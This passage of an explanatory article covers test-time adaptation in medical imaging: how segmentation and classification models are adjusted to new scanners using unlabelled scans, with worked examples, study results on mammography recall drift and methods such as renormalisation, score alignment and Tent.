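# Test-time adaptation in medical imaging: when models update themselves on unlabelled scans from new scanners and vendors

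## What it means for a model to adapt to unlabelled scans

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model, its inputs or its outputs during use, using only unlabelled test images. In medical imaging, the usual reason to adapt is a new scanner. For example, a hospital might use a segmentation model, which outlines organs or lesions pixel by pixel, trained on images from one manufacturer's machines. If the hospital then starts using another manufacturer's machines, the outlines may become less accurate. Adaptation is meant to recover the lost accuracy without asking a radiologist to draw new outlines.

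Alis, Yergin and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-vendor performance of deep learning in segmenting acute ischemic lesions*, trained a network to outline fresh strokes on MRI from three hospitals with Siemens scanners. They compared its outlines with reference outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. The network's median score was 0.858 on other patients from those hospitals, but 0.734 on patients from three hospitals with GE scanners. A radiologist who outlined the same GE scans reached 0.867. The network's median lesion volume on the GE scans was also too low, at 2.15 millilitres against 3.18 in the neuroradiologists' outlines. Doctors use lesion volume in treatment decisions. The GE scans came from different hospitals as well as different scanners, so some of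 the drop may have causes other than the vendor.

A model's source is the data its developers trained it on, and its target is the data from the new site. The original model is the model as they trained and validated it, before any adaptation.

### Same patient, different pixel values

MRI brightness has no standard unit. Hardware, software and scan settings all affect a pixel's value, and *Image harmonization improves consistency of intra-rater delineations of MS lesions* notes that two scans of nominally the same type differ somewhat even when they come from the same machine at different times. Radiologists can usually interpret scans despite these differences, but a network computes directly with the pixel values. According to *MR Intensity Normalization Methods Impact Sequence Specific Radiomics Prognostic Model Performance*, the variation has no major effect on clinical diagnosis but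 drastically affects automated steps such as segmentation.

Scanning the same people on several machines isolates the scanner's effect on the images. In *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 healthy volunteers on six scanners each, from three vendors. They note that some earlier studies found differences between scanners for one person comparable to the differences between people. Aligning the scan protocols only partly helps, because hardware limits differ and the same nominal settings do not always produce the same images. Two of the Philips scanners also received software upgrades during the study, which can change a scanner's images even when the hardware stays the same.

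Tissue slides have a similar problem, since both the stain and the slide scanner affect colour. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) digitised 48 stained slides on five scanners and cut out 480 regions, each with five aligned images of the same cells. The scanners' colour statistics overlapped heavily when all the images were pooled, and most of the differences became clear only when the team compared each image with its match from a reference scanner. They then ran a tissue-segmentation model on all the images and compared its outputs across scanners. The average Dice over the ten pairs of scanners was 0.849, and the lowest for any pair was 0.756. These scores measure consistency but not correctness, since a model could make the same mistake on all five images of a region.

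Such changes are called acquisition shift, meaning that the images are acquired differently while the patients stay comparable. Acquisition shift does not always reduce accuracy. In *Improving the Generalizability of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Segmentation on CMR Images*, a heart segmentation model trained only on Siemens scans did about equally well on Philips scans. CT, unlike MRI, has a physical intensity scale. For CT, *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* reports median Dice scores of 0.829, 0.832 and 0.850 for GE, Siemens and Philips, though the subgroups were small.

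How well a model handles a change of vendor also depends on the direction of the change. Full, Isensee and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI*, trained one heart model on Philips scans and another on Siemens scans. The Philips model's score fell from 0.90 on Philips scans to 0.61 on Siemens scans, while the Siemens model's score fell only from 0.89 on Siemens scans to 0.84 on Philips scans. The researchers could not explain the difference. Knowing which two vendors are involved is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs to adapt.

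### Four ways to handle a new scanner

Test-time adaptation competes with three older responses, and they differ mainly in the data that each one requires.

| Response | Source images at adaptation | Target images | Target labels | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | No | No | No | Never |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, in advance | Yes | In a training run before use |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Yes | Yes, in advance | No | In a training run before use |
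| Test-time adaptation | No | Only the scans in hand | No | During use |

Fine-tuning continues the original training on a smaller set of labelled target scans. Alis and colleagues fine-tuned their Siemens-trained network on labelled scans from 397 GE patients, with about 20 further passes through the data, and its median Dice on GE scans rose from 0.734 to 0.832.

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. A common version penalises differences between the network's internal features for source and target images. Another trains a separate network to redraw target images in the style of the source. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, define test-time adaptation, in contrast, as needing neither the source data nor an additional training stage at the target.

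A fixed model doesn't change after training, so its developers try to prepare it for new scanners in advance. Full and colleagues trained an ensemble on heart scans from Siemens and Philips scanners, and heavily altered the images' brightness, contrast and shape during training. The ensemble won an international challenge and scored only slightly lower on scans from GE and Canon, neither of which was in its training data. Any adaptation method has to beat a fixed model trained this carefully.

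### Renormalisation, worked through

The simplest adaptation replaces a few stored numbers. A normalisation step subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

*Bridging global context and local precision using a disagreement-based region specific ensemble* applies this formula to raw brain MRI, excluding the empty background so that it does not skew the result. Many networks repeat the step in their inner layers, using means and variances saved from training, which are called the normalisation statistics.

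Suppose the source images have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and images from the new scanner have a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 30. Normalising a pixel of 160 from the new scanner with the source statistics gives (160 − 100)/20 = 3.0, an extremely bright value. Normalising it with the new scanner's statistics gives (160 − 130)/30 = 1.0, which is moderately bright and the same value a pixel of 120 had on the old scanner. If the new scanner turns every old value v into 1.5v − 20, then 120 becomes 160, and replacing the source statistics with the new ones cancels the change of scanner exactly. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) lists this replacement, under the name BNAdapt, among the existing methods.

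The cancellation assumes that the scanner changes brightness linearly, but *Image harmonization* warns that simple scaling generally cannot correct the differences between MRI scans. The cancellation also assumes that the scanner caused the change. If the mean had risen to 130 because more of the new patients had bright lesions, the same arithmetic would make those lesions look ordinary.

### The first medical method

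In *Test-time adaptable neural networks for robust medical image segmentation* (2020), Karani, Erdil and colleagues replaced the straight line with a small neural network. The paper appeared in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2021 and was, to their knowledge, the first to use test-time adaptation to handle scanner differences in medical image segmentation.

One test-time adaptation system has two networks in series. A three-layer normaliser, N, alters an image's contrast but keeps its size, and a much deeper segmenter, S, then outlines the anatomy. Both learn together from labelled source scans. At the new site, S stays frozen and only N changes, separately for each test image. Because N is shallow and works on small neighbourhoods of pixels, it can alter contrast but can do little to add or move an organ.

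The signal for the update comes from a third network, a denoising autoencoder D. The team took correct source outlines, damaged them by copying up to 200 small cubes to random places, and trained D to restore the originals. D thus turns an implausible anatomy into a plausible one. For a test image x, the method searches for the normaliser settings φ that minimise

L(z, D(z)), where z = S(N_φ(x))

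and L is one minus the Dice overlap. If the predicted outline already resembles source anatomy, D hardly changes it and the loss is small. The search runs for 500 steps on a brain and 7,500 on a prostate or heart, and keeps the settings at which z and D(z) agree best. The first image from a new scanner took about an hour. Later images took about 12 minutes when the search started from the first image's settings.

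The results below also include HD95, the 95th-percentile distance between the predicted and reference boundaries. Lower values are better. Stray patches far from the organ raise HD95 sharply but barely affect Dice.

| Target scans | Original model, Dice / HD95 | Normaliser adapted, Dice / HD95 | Whole network adapted, Dice / HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain (Caltech) | 0.753 / 18.0 | 0.800 / 10.1 | 0.671 / 5.0 |
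| Prostate (Zurich) | 0.769 / 55.8 | 0.790 / 28.1 | 0.718 / 15.5 |
| Prostate (PROMISE12) | 0.786 / 26.9 | 0.858 / 9.5 | 0.606 / 16.1 |
| Heart (RVSC) | 0.744 / 13.9 | 0.742 / 15.3 | 0.713 / 4.8 |

Adapting the normaliser helped on the brain and both prostate collections. On the heart, it did not improve Dice and made HD95 slightly worse, so the improvement was less consistent than the abstract claims. On the Zurich prostate scans, passing the original model's outline through D once gave 0.789, practically the same as the full procedure. The brain figures need some care because their reference outlines came from a software package, not from experts.

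Adaptation falls short both because D is an imperfect guide and because the normaliser is small. Karani and colleagues separated these effects by adapting the normaliser with the true outlines of the Caltech brains instead of D. Dice was 0.831, compared with 0.800 under D and 0.896 for a network trained on labelled Caltech scans. A perfect signal would thus have added about 0.03, and the normaliser was too small to close the remaining gap of 0.065.

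### The update cannot measure its own success

Dice and HD95 require a reference outline, and measures for models that give a diagnosis require the true diagnosis. The most common of these is AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used AUROC to score predictions of a gene mutation in 323 lung-cancer specimens, each scanned on six devices, with laboratory tests as the reference. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed cut-off flags too many patients. Checking calibration can reveal this shift, because among cases to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent have the disease.

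None of these can guide an update on unlabelled scans. The update must instead optimise a stand-in computed from the images and the model's own outputs. Karani and colleagues use agreement with D, while other methods use the model's confidence. If two experts outlined the same scans differently, the update would be identical whichever of them was right, because it uses neither set of outlines. Whether the update raises accuracy depends on a link between the stand-in and the truth, which the unlabelled scans cannot confirm.

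Karani and colleagues checked the link on labelled test scans and found that agreement with D correlated with true Dice. But the last column of their results shows how the link can fail. When they let the same signal change the whole network, the outlines became more plausible and less accurate around the edges. Compared with the original model, HD95 improved and Dice worsened on all four collections. A site without labels would have seen only that the outlines were becoming more plausible.

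Later work on heart MRI has also found that updating a model does not necessarily improve it. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that adaptation left the average Dice score about the same but made 58.7 per cent of cases worse. In *When Online Adaptation Hurts*, a draft without uncertainty estimates, Huang (2026) reports five methods that on average scored below the unadapted model.

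### Why sites want it anyway

Labelling scans takes a lot of expert time. Alis and colleagues needed six neuroradiologists, each with over ten years' experience, to outline strokes by hand in almost 7,000 patients, and each reader made three separate outlines for each test patient. These labels covered one disease, one type of scan and two vendors.

Privacy rules restrict unsupervised domain adaptation most, because it needs the source images for every new target. Sending patient scans between institutions often requires regulatory and privacy clearance, as Karani and colleagues point out, while a trained network is much easier to send. In their experiments, test-time adaptation did about as well without the source images when only the scanner had changed, scoring 0.800 on the Caltech brains against 0.798 for the feature-matching form of domain adaptation. When the type of MRI contrast changed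 as well, it scored 0.733, against 0.813 for the method that redraws images in the source style.

Retraining also takes time. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* argues that fine-tuning and unsupervised domain adaptation both require retraining on large target datasets at every new shift. Collecting scans does delay training, but the datasets may not need to be large. When Full and colleagues added labelled target patients to the training set of their heart model, the benefit levelled off at about 15 patients. However, they trained on those patients together with the source scans, so a hospital that receives only the finished network could not repeat the procedure.

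## Establish what changed between sites before updating the model

A new site can differ in more than its scanner. Its patients may be older or sicker, its radiologists may outline lesions by a different rule, and some patients may have diseases that were absent from the training data. An update that helps with one of these changes can do harm under another, so the people who run the model need to identify what changed before choosing a remedy.

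Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify the possible changes by which part of the process that produces the images and labels is affected. They write X for the image, Y for the label the model should predict, and Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image is an imperfect measurement of the anatomy.

| Type of shift | What differs at the new site | Example | Possible remedy |
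|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | P(X given Z): how anatomy becomes pixels | New scanner, resolution or protocol | Normalise or translate the images |
| Population | P(Z): the patients' anatomy | Different ages, sexes or ethnic groups | Often none, if training covered such patients |
| Prevalence | P(Y): how common each diagnosis is | More cancer among the people scanned | Reweight using the new prevalence |
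| Manifestation | P(Z given Y): how a disease shows in the body | A tumour that looks different in children | None without strong assumptions |
| Annotation | P(Y given X): how experts label an image | Another grading scale or outlining rule | Relabel some or all of the cases |

Findings absent from training are a further problem. Castro and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a model's performance on kinds of variation that its training data lacked. A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses has to label an unfamiliar disease as one of them. An update that makes the model more confident in its own predictions can then entrench the mistake.

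### What an unlabelled image can reveal

How much can be learned from the images alone depends on whether the label was made from the image or the disease caused the image's appearance. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline would change, because the radiologist draws it by looking at the image, but a biopsy result would not, because the disease was there first and caused the appearance.

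When the image causes the label, the distribution of images contains no information about the rule that links image to label. Castro and colleagues conclude that adding unlabelled images to the training data in theory cannot help with most segmentation tasks, though it may help in practice, for example by making an imperfect model less variable.

Their argument concerns training and does not rule out adapting to a new scanner. Unlabelled images from that scanner contain information about what changed, which is how anatomy becomes pixels. Karani and colleagues' normaliser could correct contrast without learning anything new about where a radiologist would draw a boundary. In annotation shift, the change is in how people label the scans. If two hospitals have identical scans but one includes the swelling around a tumour in its outlines, no quantity of unlabelled scans will reveal the difference.

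### One set of outputs, several explanations

Even when the images change, more than one cause could explain the change. For example, a classifier might flag 90 per cent of patients with a disease and 10 per cent of those without it. If 10 per cent of patients at the source hospital have the disease, the classifier flags 180 in every 1,000, of whom 90 have the disease and 90 do not.

At a new site, the model flags 260 of every 1,000 scans. The disease may be twice as common there, in which case 180 flags are correct and 80 are false. Or the disease may be as common as before, with 90 correct flags, and the new scanner may have raised the number of false ones to 170. The scores need correction only if the scanner is responsible.

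The distribution of scores is more informative than a single count. If only prevalence has changed, the new distribution must be a mixture of the old distributions for ill and healthy patients, in new proportions. However, a change of scanner can produce a very similar distribution. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on breast tissue from one hospital and applied it to tissue from another, with different stains and slide scanners. The classifier labelled 85.0 per cent of the image patches normal, but only 49.6 per cent were. Anyone who saw only the predictions could have concluded that tumours were rare at the second hospital. Updating the model to be more confident then made it label every patch normal.

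The problem is hardest when the scanner and the patients change together. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain tumour model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients. A clinic then uses the model with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners on patients with a different spread of ages. Age affects the brain's size and appearance and the mix of tumour types. Because every 1.5-tesla scan comes from the new patient group, comparing the old and new scans cannot show how much of the difference is due to the scanner.

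To separate the effects of scanner and patient differences, a site needs cases in which only one of them varies. Warrington and colleagues, for example, scanned each volunteer on six scanners. Studies of vendor differences, such as Alis and colleagues' comparison of Siemens and GE hospitals, often lack such cases.

Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, give an example with both kinds of change. They trained a tumour segmentation model on MRI from 1,251 adults, then adapted it to 60 African cases, including scans from low-field machines, and to 261 children with brain tumours from several institutions. Without adaptation, the model's mean Dice was 0.784 on the African scans and 0.392 on the children's.

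Five of the eight existing adaptation methods tested scored below the original model on the African scans, and four scored below it on the children's. Two methods improved results on the African scans but worsened them on the children's, and three others had the opposite pattern. Some of these differences are small, and the original model's score on the children's scans varied by about 0.018 between repeated runs. The paper's own method scored highest on both groups, but only 0.420 on the children's scans. Because the equipment and the patients changed together, the experiment cannot show which change the methods failed to handle.

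### A software upgrade in breast screening

Breast screening provides cleaner evidence, since a service examines thousands of similar women on a few types of machine. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 past screening examinations from one Scottish region. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.1117 means the woman should be recalled for further tests.

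At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7 per cent of the women, compared with the 5.0 per cent the screening service had recalled. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked women with cancer above most others, but its scores were too high for the threshold. All five mammography machines were the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia's vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had trained and tested it on images from Hologic and other machines and calibrated it on an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on this one. Knowing only the manufacturer would not have been enough to predict the problem.

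Kheiron then chose a new threshold of 0.2938 using a calibration set of 16,204 examinations from the same service, only some of which were among the 55,916. With this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on four of the machines, each at a different date. Mia had not changed, but the image headers, which record how a machine made each image, linked the jumps to an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall ranged from 8.3 to 13.2 per cent under the old version and from 23.8 to 38.6 per cent under the new one.

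The timing makes a change in patients an unlikely explanation. The machines belonged to one service, so a sudden rise in disease would have had to appear at each machine when it was upgraded. The first human reader's recall rate also did not jump. It ranged from 3.8 to 6.9 per cent by month before the upgrade and from 2.5 to 7.9 per cent after it.

Kheiron finally set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. On the 45,444 of the 55,916 examinations not used for calibration, this cut Mia's recall rate from 48.3 to 13.0 per cent, still above the first human reader's 5.4 per cent. Of the 303 women whose cancers the screening had detected, Mia would have recalled 277 with the new thresholds and 298 with the original one, while the first human reader recalled 261. The new thresholds did not change the network, but choosing them required labels, including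 those for 200 women with confirmed cancer and 35 further cancer cases from after the upgrade. The study covers only one product at one centre.

The cause is much harder to identify when several things change. In a larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five English screening services. The system recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on the older Hologic model, but the two groups of women may also have differed.

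They then ran the system at two of the services without letting it influence care. It flagged 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so after about two weeks the team used recall rates to set higher thresholds. The system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

The data behind the initial thresholds were about eight years old. Kelly and colleagues list newer machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a different case mix as possible reasons for the drift. Cancer was also more common among the women examined after the adjustment than among those examined before it. Human recall rates on the same women offer some check on case mix, but a less reliable one when the readers' habits have changed.

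### Aligning the scores, step by step

Choosing a threshold from confirmed cancers takes time that a screening service may not have. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a correction that needs only unlabelled images. The team included Kheiron staff, but tested the method on its own standard network, not on Mia.

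They set the network's threshold on 3,221 cases from a Hologic machine so that sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, equalled specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. The correction, called unsupervised prediction alignment, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the reference cases, and record for each score what fraction of the images scored that much or less.
2. Do the same with a batch of unlabelled images from the new scanner. The main experiment used 1,000 cases, with four images each.
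3. Fit a chain of straight-line segments that maps each score from the new scanner to the reference score of the same rank.
4. Pass every later score from that scanner through the map, and compare the result with the old threshold.

In symbols, where F gives the fraction of images at or below a score, the corrected score is

s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

Suppose 90 per cent of images from the new scanner score 0.60 or less, and 90 per cent of images from the reference scanner score 0.40 or less. The map turns 0.60 into 0.40. With a threshold of 0.45, the model would flag an image with a score of 0.60 before the correction but not afterwards.

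Roschewitz and colleagues measured the effect with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A test no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1.

| New scanner | Country | Youden's index before | Youden's index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The correction more than doubled the index on the Giotto machine. On the Siemens and GE machines, it largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity, which would help a site that values that balance, but it left the index, which combines the two, practically unchanged. The Giotto images also came from a different country than the reference images, so the scanner alone may not explain the largest gain.

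Alignment had a clearer effect on calibration. On an unseen scanner, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of cancer fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference cases. Moving the threshold alone would have left the probabilities wrong. Just 250 cases from the new scanner were enough to restore the balance.

Alignment assumes that the model still ranks patients as well as before and that the disease is about as common at the new site as in the reference set. The map preserves the order of the scores, so it leaves AUROC unchanged and cannot restore lost ranking ability. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic recalibration when staff at a site know too little about what caused the shift.

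### When the new site has less disease

The classifier from the earlier example shows what happens when the prevalence assumption fails. At the source hospital, where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, it flags 180 patients in every 1,000. The new site has an equivalent scanner but only 5 per cent disease. Without any correction, the model would flag

0.90 × 50 + 0.10 × 950 = 45 + 95 = 140

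patients per 1,000, which is right for this population. Alignment forces the new scores into the old distribution, in which 18 per cent of patients are above the threshold. The model therefore flags 180 patients, 40 more than it should.

The site has 50 ill patients per 1,000 and the model had already flagged 45 of them, so at least 35 of the 40 extra flags go to healthy people. False flags rise from 95 to at least 130. The unlabelled scores would not reveal this increase, because after alignment their distribution looks exactly as expected.

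In general, the number of extra flags per patient is

(old prevalence − new prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. When the new site has more disease than the old one, the result is negative. At a site with 15 per cent disease, alignment would remove 40 flags per 1,000, and some of the patients who lost them could be ill.

The formula also helps to explain why the method worked in breast screening. Cancer was present in 2.5 per cent of the reference images and 1.8 or 1.9 per cent of those from the new scanners. With a Youden's index of about 0.65, a difference of 0.7 percentage points adds about 5 flags per 1,000 images. The error could be much larger if a hospital aligned scores from a specialist clinic to a reference set from general screening. A site that knows its own prevalence can first resample the reference set to match, as Roschewitz and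 colleagues suggest. In the example, a reference set with 5 per cent disease would bring the flags back to 140.

### Methods that identify the type of shift

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method for identifying the type of shift from unlabelled images, so that a site can avoid applying a prevalence correction to a scanner problem or the reverse. The method distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift (a change in the images, from the scanner or the patients), and a mixture of both.

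The method begins with two statistical tests that compare the new images with a reference set. One compares the model's predicted probabilities, and the other compares image features from a separate network trained without diagnostic labels. If either test finds a difference, the method estimates the new prevalence from the model's predictions, resamples the reference set to match it, and repeats both tests.

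If the features match after the resampling, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the method compares the predictions again. If the predictions no longer differ, it reports a mixture of prevalence shift and covariate shift. Otherwise it reports covariate shift alone.

Both tests are needed because they detect different changes. With 250 mammography examinations from the new site, the test on predictions detected only 25 per cent of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80 per cent. For changes in prevalence, the test on predictions did much better. A site that monitors only its model's outputs could therefore miss most scanner changes.

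Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, using repeated samples in which they varied the mix of diagnoses, scanners or patients' sex.

| Actual shift | Sample from the new site | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations | 89% |
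| Mixed, all kinds | 1,000 images | 85% |
| Scanner and prevalence together, mammograms | 1,000 images | 79% |
| Scanner and prevalence together, chest X-rays | 1,000 images | 77% |

These are averages over shifts of different sizes, and small shifts needed more images. On retinal photographs, the method identified every mixture of acquisition and prevalence shift, but this was probably easier because the three collections differed in country, camera and image quality. On chest X-rays, where the images came from different scanners within a single collection, it was wrong in nearly a quarter of the mixed cases.

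The estimate of prevalence can be wrong because it comes from a model whose predictions the scanner may have distorted. At the pathology hospital where Nielen and colleagues saw the classifier fail, 15.0 per cent of its predictions were tumours, while the true share was 50.4 per cent. At another hospital, the figures were 37.2 and 50.2 per cent, and the same kind of update did not make the model collapse. An independent estimate of prevalence, for example from biopsy results or a disease registry, would reveal such a gap before anyone updates the model.

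Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because it classes both as covariate shift. It would therefore not resolve Castro and colleagues' brain tumour example. The evaluation also did not include annotation shift or diseases absent from training. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding patient and scanner records to the analysis, and a site can examine those records without any new method.

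### What to check first

The image headers are the best place to start, since they led de Vries and colleagues to the software upgrade. A site can group the model's scores by machine, software version and scan setting, and look for the date when the scores changed. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines seven such details, including machine version, X-ray exposure, compression force and breast thickness. Breast thickness depends on the woman as well as on the compression, so the headers can also point to a change of patients.

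Preprocessing errors can be mistaken for the effects of a new scanner. Deng and colleagues had to remove the skull from the children's scans to make them consistent with the others, and they resized and normalised every scan before giving it to the model. If a hospital's installation omits one of these steps, the model receives images unlike those in its training data. To check for this, the site can process a few of the original validation scans on its own system and compare the outputs with the developer's. If the same file produces a different result, the cause is the software, not the scanner or the patients.

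The AI product may also have changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that vendors regularly update commercial mammography models, so a site needs to log the model's versions as well as the scanner's software versions.

The site should next check for differences in case mix by comparing age, sex, reason for referral and known prevalence with the source data. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the first human reader recalled 11.8 per cent of women attending their first screening but 5.5 per cent of women overall, so a month with many first-time attenders could raise the recall rate without any technical fault. The site should also find out how patients came to be in each dataset. In an example from Castro and colleagues, doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a model trained on biopsied lesions is trained on an unrepresentative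 sample. Finally, the site should compare its labelling instructions with those for the source data, because a different outlining rule will not be visible in the images.

If the records point to a single technical change, a fixed correction may be enough. The site could resample scans to the source resolution, apply the same brightness conversion to every scan from one machine, or ask the manufacturer to restore an earlier image-processing setting. It can test such a correction once and then leave it unchanged, whereas an adapting model may treat tomorrow's scan differently from today's. If the model still ranks patients well and only its scores have shifted, as in Scotland, a separate threshold for each software version may be enough. The Scottish team knew the ranking was intact because it had access to confirmed diagnoses. If AUROC has fallen, neither a new threshold nor score alignment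 can restore it, so the site has to change the input images or the network itself.

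## Choose what the update may change and which signal drives it

An adaptation method changes a set of numbers, such as a scan's pixel values or a network's weights, to improve a signal computed without labels. The choice of numbers and the choice of signal depend on each other. For example, using the plausibility signal of Karani and colleagues to adjust only a small contrast network raised Dice on brain scans, but using it to adjust every weight lowered Dice.

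Yu and colleagues sort methods by whether they adapt the input image, the network's internal features, or its outputs, or use prior knowledge of anatomy. Changing only the input disturbs the model least, because the network stays as its developers validated it.

### Changing the scan

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from broad, gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Yu and colleagues describe a method that replaces the amplitudes of the broadest waves with those of source images, then converts the result back into an image. The fine detail doesn't change, so most edges stay in place. The method takes little computation, but the site needs source amplitudes, which a developer could supply as an average without sending any patient's scan.

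The method assumes that the scanner mainly affects the broad waves. A large area of fluid or swelling also contributes to them, so replacing their amplitudes can make that area fainter. Yu and colleagues note that distorted structures remain a problem when slice thickness or scanning protocol varies.

Another option is to pass every pixel through an adjustable brightness curve. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SAM-aware Test-time Adaptation for Universal Medical Image Segmentation*, do this for the Segment Anything Model, or SAM, a general segmentation network trained on 1.1 billion outlines in everyday images. SAM expects three colour channels, while a CT or MRI scan has one. The method makes each channel with its own curve:

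B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3t(1 − t)²P₁ + 3t²(1 − t)P₂ + t³P₃

Here t is a pixel's original brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and B(t) is its new brightness. Each curve has four adjustable values, P₀ to P₃, so the three curves have 12. If the four values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the curve leaves the image unchanged.

A curve changes all pixels of equal brightness in the same way, so it cannot add or move an organ, but it can erase one. If all four values are equal, every pixel gets the same brightness. Even a partly flattened curve can make a lesion blend into the tissue around it.

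### Redrawing the scan with a generative model

A generative model can redraw the whole scan in the style of the source scanner. In *Test-Time Adaptation in Optical Coherence Tomography Using Trajectory-Aligned Time-Independent Flow*, Hucke, Pinetz and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the retina in cross-section. Their source scanner, the Spectralis, has less noise than the Cirrus and Topcon devices, which they treat as low-cost scanners.

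The method relies on flow matching. During training, it mixes each clean Spectralis image y with random noise z₀:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + ty

The mixture goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the clean image at t = 1. A network learns to predict y from the mixture. Moving from pure noise towards the network's prediction in 100 small steps produces a new, synthetic retinal image.

To adapt a real scan, the method treats it as a half-finished synthetic image:

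1. Before use, generate 100 synthetic images and store the average distribution of pixel values at each step.
2. Adjust the new scan's pixel values until their distribution matches the stored one for a chosen step.
3. Run the remaining steps to remove the noise.
4. Give the cleaned image to the original segmentation network.

The second step is needed because a real scanner's noise differs from the artificial noise used in training. On Cirrus scans, the original segmentation network had a mean Dice of 0.391 over three kinds of retinal lesion. Ordinary flow matching raised this to 0.508, and matching the pixel distributions raised it to 0.560. It reached 0.586 when the network also no longer received an expected noise level for its input. A network trained on labelled Cirrus scans scored 0.616.

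Training the generator took about 80 hours. Cleaning one cross-section takes about 2.2 seconds, so a volume of 128 takes nearly five minutes.

Generative translation typically errs by adding a structure that the patient does not have or removing one that the patient does. Where the scan is unclear, the generator fills it in with what source images usually contain. Hucke and colleagues acknowledge that their method could in theory invent structures, since no part of it compares the result with the original scan, but they did not see this happen. Their Dice scores cover only the annotated lesions, so they would not reveal other kinds of invented structure. Some earlier methods do compare the two images, but at reduced resolution, which the team notes can blur or remove small lesions.

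Translation can also do harm when the scanners differ only slightly. The redrawing network that Karani and colleagues tested did well when the type of MRI contrast changed. But on the Caltech brain scans, where the contrast stayed the same, it scored 0.639, compared with 0.753 for the original model. On the heart scans, it scored 0.167, compared with 0.744 for the original model.

Realistic image translation does not guarantee accurate outlines. In *DG-TTA*, Weihsbach, Kruse and colleagues (2025) used an existing diffusion method to turn abdominal MRI into CT-like images for a segmentation network trained on CT. The images were convincing, but the outlines had a mean Dice of only 0.107. The method translated one slice at a time, and the outlines were scattered when stacked into a volume.

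### Normalisation statistics and Tent

Replacing the normalisation statistics requires a forward pass but no training. The new means and variances usually come from a batch of scans, so one patient's result can depend on which other patients are in the batch. The batch also needs roughly the same mix of anatomy and disease as the source data.

A normalisation layer usually has two further numbers for each channel, a scale γ and a shift β, which it applies after normalising:

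x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, introduced a method that updates these numbers as well. The scales and shifts make up less than 1 per cent of a typical network's parameters. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. Compute new values of μ and σ from the batch, layer by layer, in place of the source values.
2. Make predictions and calculate their average entropy H.
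3. Change each scale and shift slightly in the direction that lowers H.
4. Use the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

The images that cause an update therefore do not benefit from it, unless the site runs them through the network again. The third step, where η is the step size, is

γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

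H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

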